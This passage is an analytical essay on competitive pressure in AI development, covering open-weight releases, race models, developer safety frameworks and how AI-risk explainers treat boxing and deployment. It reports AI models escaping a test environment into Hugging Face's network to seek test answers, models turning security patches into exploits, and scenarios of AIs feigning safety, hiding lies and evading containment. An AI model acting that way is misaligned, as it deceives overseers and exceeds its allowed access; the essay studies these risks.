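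These are strong examples, but a model that diagnoses cassava leaves is small enough to fit on a phone and wouldn't help anyone hack into a bank. The worst dangers come from models close to the frontier, but many of the benefits of openness come from models well behind it. A developer could keep those benefits by publishing its weaker models and withholding the strongest, as OpenAI did in August 2025.

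Withholding the strongest model's weights makes outside scrutiny of it harder. Researchers who have a model's weights can look inside it, retrain it and check its developer's safety claims without asking permission, and AISI lists some kinds of safety research among the benefits of open weights. Experiments on a weaker model may not reveal how the strongest one behaves. A developer could give selected outsiders deeper access to its closed models, but the developer would then decide who inspects them.

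Open models also help defenders, as an incident in July 2026 showed. Two of OpenAI's closed models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's network, apparently looking for the answers to the test. Schneier wrote in Foreign Policy that Hugging Face could not use the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic to analyse the attack, because both companies had limited what their models would do in cybersecurity. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai.

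This also gives some support to The Batch newsletter's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier*, which accuses a few frontier developers of portraying open models as dangerous and their own as "safe". These companies have a commercial interest in that comparison, but it could still be true.

### Whether the added risk is small

Defenders of open weights usually ask how much a release adds to what attackers can already do. For years, "very little" was a reasonable answer. GPT-2 caused no known disaster, and OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous produced a model weaker than one the company already offered. A model that cannot carry out an attack also adds little risk, however widely people copy it, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, the security company's own test.

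This answer became much weaker in 2026, at least for hacking. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about twenty hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The two institutes concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it a way in, but many small businesses have such systems.

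Kimi K3.1 Pro followed about three months later and scored much higher on Moonshot's own test. AISI found that the gap between open and closed models had stayed about the same, but that open models had become better at hacking. A steady lag of a few months is therefore not reassuring in itself, because the models that anyone can download and alter keep improving along with the best closed ones.

These results come from tests, which do not measure how much damage criminals have done with open models. Schneier accepts that such models are dangerous but thinks restrictions are futile, because an attacker can always turn to an open model and any American lead is now only a few months long. He would rather give defenders the best AI available. His argument is strong against the hope of keeping these abilities secret for good, but it undervalues a delay of a few months, which can be long enough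 to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix to users.

The last of these steps can be the slowest. Mozilla publishes the code that fixes a security flaw in Firefox before the update reaches everyone's computer, and the fix reveals where the flaw is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Mozilla had already repaired these flaws, but users without the update were still exposed.

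## How competition changes what a developer will risk

The calculation for the twenty-one teams assumed that each had a fixed chance of withholding a dangerous model, but real developers adjust to what they expect from one another. A developer can sincerely prefer to be careful and still cut its precautions because it expects to lose money, influence or security if it is slower than its rivals. This expected loss is called *competitive pressure*.

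*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) uses a short mathematical model to work out how strong the effect could be. In the model, every team dislikes disasters and would be perfectly careful if it had no rivals.

### Two careful teams in a race

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a *capability*, c, which measures how quickly it could finish if it took no precautions. It chooses a *safety level*, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

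Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's *enmity*, or how much it minds a rival succeeding. At e = 0 the team is just as happy for another team to build a safe AI, while at e = 1 it considers that as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. The leader would like to choose s = 1. But the follower can win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, and its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect (1 − e) × s. So the follower gains by overtaking only if

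s − Δ > (1 − e) × s,

which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can remove the temptation by cutting its own safety to Δ/e, and has no reason to cut further. It therefore chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without showing the algebra.

Take a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5:

| Leader's safety level | Follower's expected value if it overtakes | Follower's expected value if it lets the leader win |
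|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

When the leader's safety level is 0.4, the follower no longer gains anything by overtaking, so the leader settles there and runs a 60% risk of disaster. With a lead of only 0.05 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.05 and the risk rises to 95%.

Both teams do worse than if they had both chosen complete safety. In the first example, the leader has an expected value of 0.4 and the follower 0.2. With complete safety, the leader would still have won, and the values would have been 1 and 0.5. Good intentions aren't enough to secure that outcome, because a follower facing a completely safe leader can raise its expected value from 0.5 to almost 0.8 by cutting corners, and the leader knows this.

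### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk across many possible races. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skipping precautions. When µ is close to zero, skill hardly matters, and every team drops its precautions altogether. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for µ = 2:

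| Enmity | Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These figures show whether each factor raises or lowers risk, but they are not forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure µ or e for real companies. Risk rises with enmity and, in this table, with the number of teams. When nobody knows the capabilities, a team in a field of five has a one-in-five chance of winning, and the extra danger it creates by cutting corners matters only if it wins. When the capabilities are public, the runner-up tends to be closer behind the leader in a larger field.

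Surprisingly, ignorance is safest, because a team that doesn't know who is close behind has no particular rival to fend off. The paper's abstract says more broadly that danger increases the more teams know, but the paper's own formulas allow exceptions. For example, with two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each knows both teams' capabilities.

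Adding teams can also occasionally lower the risk. Suppose each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and µ is 10. Going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 0.75% to 0.04%, because only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team will rarely beat four others.

Today's industry is probably closest to the case in which everyone knows everything. Developers publish test scores when they launch a model, and outsiders track how many days separate one company's result from another's.

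### What the model assumes

In the model, only the first AI matters. If coming second is nearly as good as coming first, which amounts to low enmity, a team has little reason to cut corners. The chatbot market has looked rather like this, since the lead has changed often and several companies have found customers. A developer has much more reason to race if it expects the first superhuman AI to settle who controls the future.

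Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every precaution slows a developer down. But some precautions bring benefits that make up for the delay. Training a model to follow instructions better, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Others take substantial computing power. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, by OpenAI's estimate, the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing a model needs. The monitoring software checks every token (a small piece of text that a model reads or writes) and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. A rival without such monitoring could use that computing power to make its model more capable.

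OpenAI had not been monitoring the AI model that broke into Hugging Face's network. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The race model assumes that each team knows exactly how much danger it is choosing. If real developers tend to underestimate the danger, they will take bigger risks than the formula predicts, and may do so without feeling any pressure.

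The model also gives each team a single choice, whereas real developers can watch one another and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that choose a speed at every moment, from a complete pause to racing flat out. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is past a safety threshold, which rises as safety research progresses. Both firms are more likely to hold back if safety research is fast, if exceeding the threshold is very dangerous, and if they care about the distant future.

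These conditions make restraint possible but do not guarantee it. In one version of the game, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI development can. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own choice, so each firm would keep racing as long as it expected the other to. Faster safety research makes an agreement to stop racing easier to sustain, but it is not enough by itself to stop a race.

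### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping. The company would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

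In the race model, a follower that keeps this promise has an enmity of zero. The leader can then choose complete safety even if it is only slightly ahead, because nobody is trying to overtake it. The follower gives up its chance of winning, but it should be willing to do so if it fears disaster more than defeat. OpenAI was still citing the clause in 2023, along with a cap on its investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome.

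The clause left OpenAI a way out, since the company would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close that rival was to success. People who founded a company because they thought they would be more careful than others are unlikely to conclude that a competitor deserves their help. The promise also works only if the leading developer believes it. If the leader suspects that the follower will find a reason to keep racing, it will cut its precautions anyway.

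In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles without the promise, as Euronews (2026) reported. Altman had written on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. The Charter would have let one careful project win, whereas Altman now wanted to avoid a single winner. Sharing could reduce hostility by making defeat less damaging, but it would also put powerful AI in more hands.

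OpenAI left the Charter online, and in June 2026 it still contained the promise. It is unclear whether the company considers itself bound by that promise, and a rival deciding how much to spend on safety would be unwise to count on it.

### From six months of testing to a few days

The main evidence that competition has shortened safety testing is a Financial Times investigation from April 2025. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the investigation's central comparison, that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3. Sources told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI.

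*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with OpenAI's safety testing, who described it as less thorough than before, with fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". These articles all repeat the same investigation, so they are one piece of evidence, though eight sources make it a fairly good one.

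The number of days a company spends testing a model is a poor measure of how well it tests. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI updated the same month, every covered model goes through automated tests, which can take much less time than testing by hand. OpenAI also uses slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies in biology and long sessions with human experts, for additional evidence. Its internal safety advisers can ask for one if they are still unsure after the automated tests. A company in a hurry can therefore test a model quickly without breaking its own rules.

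But automation would not explain why people involved in the testing said they lacked resources. OpenAI's revenue also depended on regular launches, so it had an obvious motive to hurry. A few months later, however, the company delayed its open model gpt-oss to run more tests. Competition probably shortened the testing of o3, but nobody has shown that the company missed a serious danger as a result.

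### Safety rules with exceptions for rivals

A *safety framework* is a developer's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A framework can keep a developer from cutting corners, as long as the rules still apply when cutting corners would be profitable. The leading developers have made some of their rules depend on what rivals do.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a section on "marginal risk", the risk that a release adds to what already exists. If another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safety requirements for that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune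 (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon after OpenAI published it.

These restrictions do limit OpenAI, and having to announce a change would let critics respond. But they make OpenAI's minimum safeguards depend on those of its least careful serious rival. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival's block only 60%. If OpenAI judged that the rival had already created most of the danger, the clause could let OpenAI lower its own rate to, say, 70%. Moonshot defended its release of Kimi K3.1 Pro with similar reasoning, which is open to the same objection.

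Rivals also influence OpenAI's decisions about ordinary releases, though less noticeably. When its safety advisers decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, they consider the baseline risk from other companies' models. This is sensible, since refusing to answer a question achieves little if other chatbots will answer it. It also means that OpenAI can accept somewhat weaker safeguards without invoking the marginal-risk clause.

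OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, says the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices.

Google DeepMind also wrote, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

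### Anthropic's revision

Anthropic at first made a firmer promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out capability levels, the protections each required, and a commitment to pause. But in a footnote to that policy, Anthropic wrote that it might lower the required protections if another frontier developer reached one of these levels, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

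Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. The current version of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), attributes the change to a "collective action problem", meaning that everyone would benefit from restraint but nobody can achieve it alone. If one responsible developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

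The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says the company cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own, but an appendix explains when it will. The strongest commitments apply to "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

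| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads, and no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
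| A competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close, and some competitor has no strong safety case | No specific commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the other three. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the appendix does not cover, and that these commitments are only a minimum. Anthropic and OpenAI both held back some work in 2026. But developers will be under the most pressure in a close race against a careless rival, and Anthropic has left itself free to decide what to do if that happens. The first row resembles the leader's choice in the race model, where a developer with a large lead chooses complete safety and becomes less safe as its lead shrinks.

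Some critics saw Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) objected that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the changes at Anthropic, replied that such specific commitments had been a mistake and that aspirational goals work better. An Anthropic executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

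*Racing to the Precipice* only partly supports this reasoning. In its model, the leading team cuts its precautions because another team is close behind. If that follower drops out, the leader has a larger margin over the next team and becomes more careful. A unilateral pause by the follower would then make the world safer, even though the follower would lose the race.

Anthropic's argument also assumes that its rivals would be careless even without competition, perhaps because they think the danger is small. If so, a careful company that stays in the race may do some good by winning or by showing others what to do. The assumption could well be true, but each company has an interest in believing it about the others, and an outsider can't easily check what a rival would do without competition.

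### Arguments that nobody has to race

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in her 2022 essay "Let's Think About Slowing Down AI" that people are too quick to assume a race. Societies have slowed or abandoned other valuable technologies, such as human cloning. And if building an AI too early would probably kill everyone, a country gains nothing by building it first. Scott Alexander similarly argued in "Most Technologies Aren't Races" (2023) that being first with technologies such as electricity or the car did not give one country lasting control over the others. AI might be different if it improved itself so quickly that a small lead became decisive, but then whether anyone could control it would matter even more than who built it.

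*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the belief that the competition is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The paper argues that racing is more dangerous and less beneficial than its supporters think, and makes opponents more likely to race too. It concludes that a country or company considering only its own interests should look for alternatives.

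This disagreement is about payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two developers each choose to be safe or unsafe throughout. A safe developer earns 59 points against a safe rival and 5.4 against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns 121.6 against a safe rival and 68 against an unsafe one, but in either case it loses everything with probability p.

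| Chance p of losing everything | Unsafe against a safe rival, on average | Unsafe against an unsafe rival, on average | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 85 | 48 | Unsafe, whatever the rival does |
| 70% | 36 | 20 | The same as the rival |
| 95% | 6 | 3 | Safe, whatever the rival does |

At 30%, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers will be unsafe and average 48 points, although they could have averaged 59 by both being safe. At 70%, a developer should be safe if it expects its rival to be safe, and cut corners if it expects its rival to cut corners. The incentives change at about 52% and 92%, but these figures depend on the invented payoffs, so we can't draw conclusions about real AI from them.

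Grace and Alexander in effect argue that many people think they are in the first row when they may be in the second or third. In the second row, telling everyone that a race is inevitable can help cause one. This is good reason to distrust a company that cites its rivals' recklessness without trying to find out whether they would stop.

Their argument is less persuasive to somebody who thinks p is low. LeCun expected engineers to avoid any serious danger, so he would see little risk in going quickly. A developer that puts p at 70% may face a rival that puts it at 10%, and the rival will race whatever the more worried developer does. To change that rival's choice, somebody has to convince it that the danger is real or increase the penalties for carelessness.

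### Lawsuits, reputation and customers

Companies already have commercial reasons to be careful. A developer may have to pay damages if its product hurts someone, and customers may leave if it leaks their data. Google kept LaMDA from the public partly because it feared liability and damage to its reputation. In the game above, risks like these raise p, the chance that an unsafe developer loses what it hoped to gain. If they raise it far enough, each developer can be safe without losing out, as long as its rival is safe too.

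Lawsuits work best for failures that are frequent, visible and small enough to pay for. A court can't collect more than a company owns. If a company worth $500 billion caused $10 trillion of damage, it could pay at most 5% of it, and the other 95% would affect its decisions only if its managers cared about the victims. Victims would also have to prove which model caused the harm, and that may be difficult after an anonymous attack.

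Concern for its reputation can make a developer more cautious or more hurried. Bard's mistake in a demonstration hurt Google, but investors had also been punishing the company for being slow. A business that wants AI to handle its accounts may pay more for a reliable system, so a careful developer can sometimes win customers. The developer has less to gain commercially from preventing a rare disaster when its customers are unaware of the risk and don't expect to be harmed.

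### Agreements to slow down together

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could reduce the danger by merging, sharing discoveries or agreeing to move away from the equilibrium together. Developers could also limit what the winner keeps by adopting a *windfall clause*, a promise to give away a large share of any enormous profits from AI, so that everyone else would lose less if a rival won.

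*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the race model and gives a formula for a firm's average payoff. With five firms, µ = 2 and public capabilities, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises that payoff from about 0.07 to 0.33. Part of the increase comes from firms minding defeat less, but the chance that the winner's AI is safe also rises from 33% to 55%.

By 2026 leading developers were themselves asking for agreements. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported on OpenAI's appeal that September. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* described Altman taking employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and expected OpenAI to struggle to get every frontier developer to agree. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the danger of building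 AI depends on what developers and societies choose to do, including whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. He rejected the idea that building AI is a roll of the dice with fixed odds.

In November, Pachocki proposed *common limits* on training. Developers would agree not to take their models past a certain measured ability until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He suggested basing the limit partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. He expects new abilities to appear as perplexity falls.

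Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out a problem with comparing companies this way. Developers usually calculate perplexity per token, and Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Two models might predict a ten-word sentence equally well, each with a total prediction error of 20 units. If one developer splits the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 20, the first will report an average error of 2 and the second will report 1. The second developer would seem much closer to the limit, although its model is no better.

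An agreement among developers to wait has to include those close behind, or its members can wait only as long as their lead lasts. If the best developer outside the agreement is four months behind, the members have about four months before it catches up and they must decide again whether to wait.

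## How explainers rewrote the argument

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. An online supplement answers further questions from readers, including "Can developers just keep the AI in a box?" Its answer begins with "They won't," a prediction about developers, whereas in 2002 Yudkowsky had answered the same question by predicting what an AI would do to its gatekeeper.

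### Two answers on one page

The If Anyone Builds It page bases this prediction on what companies were already doing. Companies connect their models to the internet and let them run code, and the limits on that code regularly fail. A note cites researchers who found 20 security holes in 11 software frameworks for building products on language models. All but one let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. An assistant that can read a customer's email also earns more than one that can't, and Microsoft and Apple were already promoting assistants with access to email, photos and calendars. The page adds that if one company kept its AI tightly constrained, the future would belong to an AI from "a more reckless actor".

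Under another heading, "It wouldn't work if they did", they keep the older reply, including the story of Alice, and correct a common misreading of it. They argue that any channel that lets an AI do something useful also lets it do harm. Many people thought the point was narrower, that a clever AI could manipulate even the most paranoid gatekeeper, which the writers think is probably true. Yudkowsky's game now appears only in a footnote.

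The supplement makes a similar argument about robots. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* says that an AI that needed a body could hack a robot or trick someone into providing one, but that companies might simply give their AIs robots and be proud of their daring.

Keeping both answers makes the case harder to dismiss, because to be reassured a reader now has to believe both that developers would use a box and that it would hold. But nearly all the evidence for "They won't" is about isolation, and most of it is about products on sale. The writers don't discuss whether a company would shelve a finished model it thought was dangerous. They also give developers too much credit when they write that AIs don't get internet access during training, since OpenAI had trained WebGPT on the live web in 2021.

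### An argument that beginners seldom heard

Scott Alexander had already argued in 2015 that careless developers have an advantage, in *Should AI Be Open?*, which he wrote just after OpenAI's founders announced their organisation. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who spends years making sure that his AI is stable and beneficial, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother. Dr. Amoral "will win any fair fight" because skipping the safety work is faster. The hope had been that the best researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good, giving him an unfair advantage. Alexander feared that publishing AI research openly would destroy this advantage, since Dr. Amoral could download Dr. Good's discoveries and switch on a superintelligence while Dr. Good was still testing.

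A few months later, Alexander wrote his FAQ for beginners. He evidently knew the argument about competition, but he discussed the cave at length and gave the twenty-one teams only a few sentences. He, at least, could have put more emphasis on competition without changing his views.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave the decision to deploy an AI its own place in the argument. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divided the path to disaster by 2070 into six steps:

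1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy these systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
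4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each step a probability that assumed the earlier steps had happened. His overall estimate was about 5% in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Readers can use these steps to calculate how much their trust in developers changes the estimate, which they couldn't do with the older "even if" arguments. For example, if someone accepts Carlsmith's other figures but thinks step 4 is only half as likely, because developers would be more careful than he expects, the total falls from 5% to 2.5%.

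His definition of deployment also avoids much of the old dispute about boxes. He counts an AI as deployed once it leaves the laboratory or test environment and gains influence in the real world, even if people act on its behalf. The superintelligence in Alexander's cave is therefore deployed as soon as somebody manufactures its cancer drug, whether or not the cave is still sealed.

Carlsmith began with a strong case for expecting caution. People don't have to use a technology unsafely just because it is hard to make safe. If nobody could build reliable aeroplanes, people would mostly not fly, and if house-cleaning robots kept killing cats, their makers would struggle to sell them. Accidents are also expensive. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Self-preservation is another reason for caution, since anyone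 who creates a doomsday virus has a strong personal interest in keeping it contained.

These incentives work best against systems that misbehave visibly. Carlsmith was more worried about a useful system that behaves well in every test and would seek power only in situations the tests did not cover. He compared it to a species of chimpanzee that scientists have engineered to be cleverer than humans, keep in a laboratory, and reward with food and entertainment for solving problems. Then a pandemic begins, and everyone knows the chimpanzees could design a vaccine. They could also help somebody win a Senate race or make a billion dollars, and people who refuse their help will lose to people who accept it.

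In this story, demand from outside the laboratory makes it hard to keep the chimpanzees isolated, whereas nobody outside Alexander's cave seemed to want anything from the superintelligence inside.

Carlsmith did not think a reckless race was inevitable. Drug companies also compete to be first, yet they haven't abandoned safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces restrain them. He left open how far the same would be true of AI. But he rejected the idea that a disaster is impossible merely because somebody would have to risk their own life to cause it. People have risked death for power, glory, an ideology or a scientific discovery, especially when they thought the risk was small. This is a good reply to Pinker, who thought the disaster scenarios required foolish engineers.

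### Cotra's company that races ahead

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, made competition part of the starting conditions. In 2022 Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagined a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Magma gives Alex a huge variety of tasks and rewards it according to human ratings and other measures of success. Cotra argued that an AI takeover was more likely than not if three assumptions held:

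- AI companies race forward, training the most powerful models they can without pausing before those models could defeat all of humanity.
- Magma's training method keeps working as models grow, until they can advance science by themselves.
- Companies make a real effort to have their models behave well from day to day, but take only the most basic precautions against a takeover.

She wrote that she assumed racing and basic precautions for the sake of argument, not because she believed they were true. Conversations about the chance of a takeover tended to turn into arguments about how people would respond to warning signs, and she wanted to find out what would happen if nobody made a special effort. Yudkowsky had done the reverse in his game, assuming a careful gatekeeper so that he could concentrate on the AI, but readers can mistake either assumption for a forecast.

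Cotra gave her own forecast separately and more briefly. She was "substantially less optimistic" than the many safety researchers who hoped that companies would advance until they reached a dangerous zone, then pause and become more careful. She expected that somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, would try to build enormously powerful AI if it was possible, and that everybody else would feel some pressure to get there first. She thought people might be able to coordinate on being more careful, but only with a lot of preparation.

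Magma is not especially reckless by the standards of real companies. During training, it keeps Alex on its own servers without free access to the internet, and can easily shut it down. It also trains Alex not to make prejudiced remarks or delete a customer's code, because nobody would buy a model that did either. After Alex passes every safety test, Magma connects it to the outside world. Anthropic took these steps in the same order with its computer-using model in 2024.

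The danger in Cotra's scenario is that Alex has learned to appear safe because appearing safe earns rewards. If Magma caught Alex trying to seize control, it would probably penalise the attempt, which could teach Alex to wait for a better opportunity. Carlsmith similarly argued that a system that loses reward whenever somebody catches it lying may learn to tell only the lies that nobody will catch.

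In Cotra's scenario, a company could be careful in every way its customers notice and still cause a catastrophe. She also observed that many researchers and executives did not seem to think a takeover was likely under these conditions. A company run by such people could sincerely believe it was being responsible while it raced ahead.

### Explainers that start from the race

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks", a 2023 paper from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, went further by making the "AI race" a category of risk in itself. It described companies that rush products to market and armies that hand decisions to machines because their enemies might do so. It suggested that military leaders who would never normally accept a 10% chance of human extinction might accept it if the alternative seemed to be a 99% chance of losing a war.

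They also used the history of industrial safety, which Pinker had cited as a reason to trust engineers. In their account, Ford found that the fuel tank of its Pinto car could explode in a collision, calculated that a repair would cost $11 per car, and sold the car without it. They blamed competition for the 737 MAX crashes too, and cost-cutting for the gas leak that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Pinker's statistics can still be right, since an industry can become much safer over a century and still have companies that knowingly sell something dangerous. But these disasters count against his claim that engineers routinely install safeguards.

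In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, also started from the premise that companies and countries were racing to build AGI. He argued that they should stop, and that governments should limit the computing power available for building it.

*The Problem*, which Soares's institute, MIRI, posted in 2025, contains the old argument and the new one in neighbouring sentences. Its main writer, Rob Bensinger, begins by saying that an AI buried deep underground, cut off from networks and people, would be harmless and useless. Alexander's argument had stopped there. Bensinger then uses that uselessness to explain why developers won't isolate AI. He writes that people are building it because they want it to change the world, and "are consequently giving it the access it needs".

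Competition plays a secondary part in MIRI's case. The institute thinks that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, whether a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship built it, so even a careful developer could avoid disaster only by not building one. MIRI cites competition mainly to explain why voluntary restraint isn't enough. If a cautious project halts, Bensinger writes, this "does nothing to prevent other, incautious projects from storming ahead". He concludes that governments need an "off switch", meaning the ability to find and shut down frontier AI projects, and that they should ban superintelligence worldwide until people know how to build it safely.

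Other writers make weaker claims about developers. In 2025 the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours replaced its 2022 general introduction to AI risk with one that concentrates on AI systems that seek power (Qureshi, 2025, *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*). In its current form, 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* makes its case in numbered claims, the fourth of which is that people *might* create power-seeking AI without enough safeguards. The existence of a few careful companies would hardly weaken that claim, though it would be awkward for a writer who had said "They won't".

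### Explainers that hardly changed

Many newcomers still read the older version of the argument. On one forum that hosts a copy of Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ*, editors have added a note calling it several years out of date but "still a solid layman's introduction". In another note, they correct his statement that no AI could pass a first-grade reading comprehension test, pointing out that GPT-4 could write computer programs and did better than 89% of people on the bar exam. They did not comment on his cave or his twenty responsible teams, although by then OpenAI was connecting GPT-4 to the internet.

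In 2023 a participant on the forum said he still gave the FAQ to laypeople, though he wished there were a more recent one. Another found it strange that nobody had written a replacement, and wondered whether the case for worrying was weak. A simpler explanation is that good introductions are hard to write, and Alexander's is unusually readable.

AI Safety Info, a question-and-answer website for newcomers, has a short entry titled *Why can't we just "put the AI in a box"*. In a copy from October 2024, the writers accept that a secure environment would make an AI safer, then explain why it might not be safe enough. They point out that prisoners escape from jail or run drug empires from inside it, and that an AI might learn to send radio signals by manipulating its own hardware, or fake a fault to attract an engineer. They finish with role-playing games in which people playing the AI have talked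 their way out. Nearly two years after ChatGPT's launch, the entry did not say whether companies were using such an environment or what it would cost them.

### What the new premise adds

The sum behind the "even if" argument also shows what the new premise adds. With C for careful developers, H for catastrophic harm, and P(H|C) for the chance of harm if developers are careful, it reads

P(H) = P(C) × P(H|C) + P(not C) × P(H|not C).

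The older explainers only had to show that harm was likely even if developers were cautious. An explainer that starts from competition can succeed even if caution would make harm unlikely, but it has to show that developers are unlikely to be cautious and that careless handling is dangerous.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.4 if developers are careless. One reader thinks careful handling nearly always works and puts P(H|C), the chance of harm if developers are careful, at 0.05. Another doubts that it works so well and puts P(H|C) at 0.35.

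| Chance that developers are careful | Overall risk for the reader who trusts careful handling | Overall risk for the reader who doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.085 | 0.355 |
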